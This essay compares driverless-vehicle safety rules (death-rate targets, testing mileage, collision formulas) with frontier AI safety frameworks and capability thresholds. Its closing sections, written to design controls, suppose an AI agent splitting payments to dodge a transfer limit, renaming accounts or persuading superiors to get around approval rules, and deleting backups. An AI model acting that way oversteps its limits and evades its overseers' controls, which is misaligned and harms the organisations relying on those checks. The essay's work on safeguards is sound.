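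In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The vehicles must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules set no overall death rate like the EU's. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, which under the draft rules had to show that any remaining risk was below an "unreasonable" level, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They must also have auditors check their safety management and keep monitoring the vehicles in service. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan and the United States among the supporters.

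A comparison with human drivers can adapt to different roads and countries, but it doesn't specify which drivers or which harms to count. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found the same gap in the EU regulation and an earlier UN rule, which both take human driving as the baseline without making clear how a manufacturer should handle concerns beyond net accident statistics. For example, a new fleet might halve total deaths while killing more pedestrians. The EU regulation partly addresses this by forbidding manufacturers to prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside.

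### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet needs a very long driving record to show how often they occur. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show compliance with the EU's figure at 95% confidence. The table converts this into distance, assuming an average of 25 miles per hour, and into years for 1,500 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

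| Death rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a death | Miles | Years for 1,500 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^-7 (American drivers) | 6 million | 150 million | 1.1 |
| 10^-7 (the EU's figure) | 30 million | 750 million | 5.5 |
| 10^-8 (ten times safer) | 300 million | 7.5 billion | 55 |

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported around 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is strong evidence about serious injuries, which are common enough to compare, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At 25 miles per hour, 127 million miles is about five million hours, so even no deaths at all would show only that the rate was below 6 × 10^-7 per hour, six times the EU's figure. Robotaxis have driven further since then, but any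 total well below 750 million miles would still be too small to show that they meet the EU's figure.

Manufacturers can shorten testing by measuring something more common than death. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when every component works, gives an example that divides the tolerated rate of harm by the chance that a given dangerous behaviour causes harm. Suppose one needless emergency stop in 10,000 killed somebody. A limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour would then allow one such stop in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hours without one would be enough to show compliance.

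The one in 10,000 figure is a harm conversion factor and has the usual difficulties. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that the standard's factors depend on the vehicle under test, so the manufacturer has to validate them too. A car that brakes harder or drives on busier roads will cause more rear-end collisions per stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes ways to split a criterion into more frequent events, and warns that overlooked dependencies between the parts can undermine the result.

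Ciuffo and colleagues also accept simulation. A manufacturer can run its software through many variations of dangerous situations, weighting each by how often it occurs on real roads, or replay recorded trips to see what a new version of the software would have done. Simulation is much faster than driving, but its results are only as good as the list of situations and the model of what the sensors miss.

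### Why the division suits cars

A vehicle's computer can log its driving time, and one hour of taxi driving in a city resembles another. In the EU, manufacturers must report on safety to the approval authority every year, and Ciuffo and colleagues expect manufacturers to be able to supply the total distance and operating time. No company has to give a regulator an equivalent count of a chatbot's uses in medicine, law or chemistry.

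Crashes are also hard to miss. EU rules require manufacturers to notify the authorities without delay when a vehicle crashes with its driving system engaged and somebody needs medical assistance, an airbag opens or the damage exceeds a threshold. Investigators may disagree about the cause of a crash, but rarely about whether it happened. By contrast, a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never connect the resulting harm with the advice, and the company may never hear about either.

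Regulators can compare self-driving cars with human drivers, because people have driven for over a century and governments count the deaths. Nobody has a human error rate for answering any question a user might ask, but a few uses of general-purpose AI come close to having a comparable baseline. For example, a hospital that uses a model to read X-rays could count the scans, find missed fractures when patients return, and compare the model's miss rate with its radiologists'.

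The manufacturer also decides in advance the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, such as the weather, time of day, type of road and area. The EU calls these conditions the operational design domain. The vehicle has to recognise when it reaches the edge of the domain and bring itself safely to a stop. These limits largely fix the operational distribution, so a death rate measured on dry roads in Phoenix doesn't have to hold on snowy roads in Oslo, because a car approved only for dry roads should not be driving there. A developer could tell a chatbot to stay within certain topics, but users could still bring up others in wording the developer never expected.

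Even for cars, a death rate doesn't account well for deliberate attacks. Ciuffo and colleagues report that there is limited experience in the EU with estimating the remaining risk from security attacks on automated vehicles, and they refer manufacturers to a separate UN regulation on cybersecurity.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models mostly use capability thresholds instead of a limit on harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise to protect a model's weights against theft and filter its answers once the model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The promise doesn't depend on how many queries the model answers.

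Companies publish these thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the ideal framework much as Koessler and colleagues did. The company states a limit on risk and uses it to justify the test scores at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If the company can't provide those safeguards, it would pause development or release.

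Regulators have built on the same documents. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a provider can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code, a company must explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, using risk tiers defined in terms of what a model can do. It may add estimates of risk but doesn't have to. As Touzet and colleagues note, the Code also requires companies to model how systemic risks could lead to harm. That is part of the work of estimating a probability, but the Code doesn't require companies to set a limit on that probability.

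California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. A company that wrote "we will keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in 100,000 a year" could, at least in principle, be caught breaking its promise, but it would be much harder to catch if it had written "we may consider further safeguards as appropriate." The fines therefore give companies a reason to stay vague, unless a regulator also specifies what a framework must contain.

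### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

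Strict marking alone doesn't explain the low scores. A company that had adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%. The same calculation gives 75% for governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. SaferAI suggests that companies can copy governance from other industries, while analysing the risks of advanced AI may need methods that nobody has finished developing. The scores are based on what companies have written down, so they may not reflect what companies do or how well they do it.

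Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which is a form of marginal risk. Car regulation uses human drivers as the baseline, which is harder for one company to shift because people don't drive worse when a company launches an unsafe robotaxi. The EU also tells manufacturers to consider the state of the art, so better technology should make the standard stricter. SaferAI warns that measuring against rivals could weaken standards across the industry. It also found that some frameworks had become less specific over time without a clear explanation.

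There is still a good reason to measure marginal risk. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, safeguards on a second model prevent little harm and may make it less useful to people who mean no harm. A company could measure marginal risk and still avoid the drift by fixing the baseline to the tools available at a set date, such as 2023, and publishing the total risk alongside the added risk.

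### Strengths and weaknesses of the substitutes

The best argument for capability thresholds is that developers can test whether a model crosses them before release, instead of learning from a biological attack that its failure rate was too high. Testing whether novices plan an attack better with the model takes weeks. It doesn't require an estimate of the number of terrorists or of the harm conversion factor, which varied a million-fold in the worked example.

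Thresholds also suit risks that don't grow with ordinary use, such as theft of the model's weights or an attack by one of the few people who would attempt a mass killing.

A company that sets its threshold at a certain test score is assuming some conversion factor from score to risk, even if it doesn't state one. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk and that test scores should be treated as inputs to a risk estimate. A score gives little information about who would attack, which targets they would choose and how the harm would follow. By setting the threshold, the company has made a judgement about all of these, and outsiders can't examine that judgement if the company never writes it down.

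Thresholds also cover only dangers that someone has thought of. SaferAI found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Frameworks concentrate on a few categories, such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They mostly leave out everyday chatbot harms, such as bad medical advice, although companies could measure the rates of these harms most easily.

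*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a mismatch between general-purpose AI and established risk management. Organisations usually decide how much risk is acceptable and define the system's intended use during planning. General-purpose models make both steps difficult because their abilities depend on the prompt and the tools that users connect, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse them. Without proposing solutions, the review sorts the problems it covers by whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with older standards, or companies haven't done what everyone recommends.

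A mixture of these reasons seems to explain the missing risk tolerance. Even if the estimates are too poor to base a release decision on, companies could publish them, with wide error bars, alongside the limit they compare them with. Outsiders could then notice if the limit rose from one year to the next.

### Guarantees alongside probabilities

All five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared back up their probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which state what must or must not happen in a given situation, with no allowance for a small failure rate. One example is aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

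The EU's rules for driverless vehicles do the same. Alongside its indicative death rate, the regulation states which collisions a vehicle must avoid. When another car cuts in front, the time left before a collision has to be long enough for braking to work. The minimum times in the regulation match the formula

t = v ÷ (2b) + r + s ÷ 2,

where v is the difference in speed, b is the braking strength (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), r is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and s is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full strength. If the difference in speed is 60 kilometres per hour, t is 1.64 seconds. A vehicle that has more time than this must avoid the collision, provided that the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. At 10 kilometres per hour, the limit is 0.48 seconds.

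An inspector can check such a rule on a test track, where a single avoidable collision is a failure. Passing doesn't prove that the vehicle would succeed every time, as the rule requires, because the test covers only a sample of situations and the vehicle's cameras may rely on a neural network that sometimes misses a car.

A general-purpose model could have similar rules, but they would be easier to enforce in the software around the model than in the model itself. If a bank's payment system rejects any transfer above €1,000 that an agent orders, that limit holds whatever the agent outputs. The payment system is ordinary software, which engineers can test thoroughly and in some cases prove correct. The bank would also need to limit the number of transfers, or an agent could send a thousand small ones.

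Permissions have gaps as well. An agent that could rename accounts might give another account a manager's name to get around a rule that only that manager can approve a payment. Engineers would have to make sure that an agent can't alter the system that identifies people or persuade someone with more authority to act on its behalf.

A version of aviation's single-failure rule could require that no irreversible action, such as deleting a hospital's backups, depend on one model's decision alone. The second check would have to be independent, so it should come from a person or from simple software that examines only the action, not from another copy of the model.

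Harmful information is much harder to guard against in this way, because the harm begins when somebody reads the answer. A developer could forbid all answers about dangerous viruses, but would need a way to identify which questions to refuse. In practice that is usually another learned model with its own failure rate, so the ban would hold only with some probability. Leaving such material out of the training data would help, but a capable model might still work out the missing parts, and users can paste in their own documents.

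Provably safe models, which Touzet and colleagues want researchers to pursue, would avoid this problem. But for a chatbot, engineers would first need to define a dangerous answer precisely, and a proof based on a poor definition would guarantee the wrong thing.

Until such proofs exist, firm guarantees will mostly come from restricting what a system can do. The EU's rules for valet parking require a car to avoid hitting anything that crosses or blocks its path, which is stricter than the rules for driverless cars on public roads. This is reasonable because the car stays inside a car park and travels at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. A company that wanted an equally firm guarantee for an AI agent would probably have to limit its work just as much.
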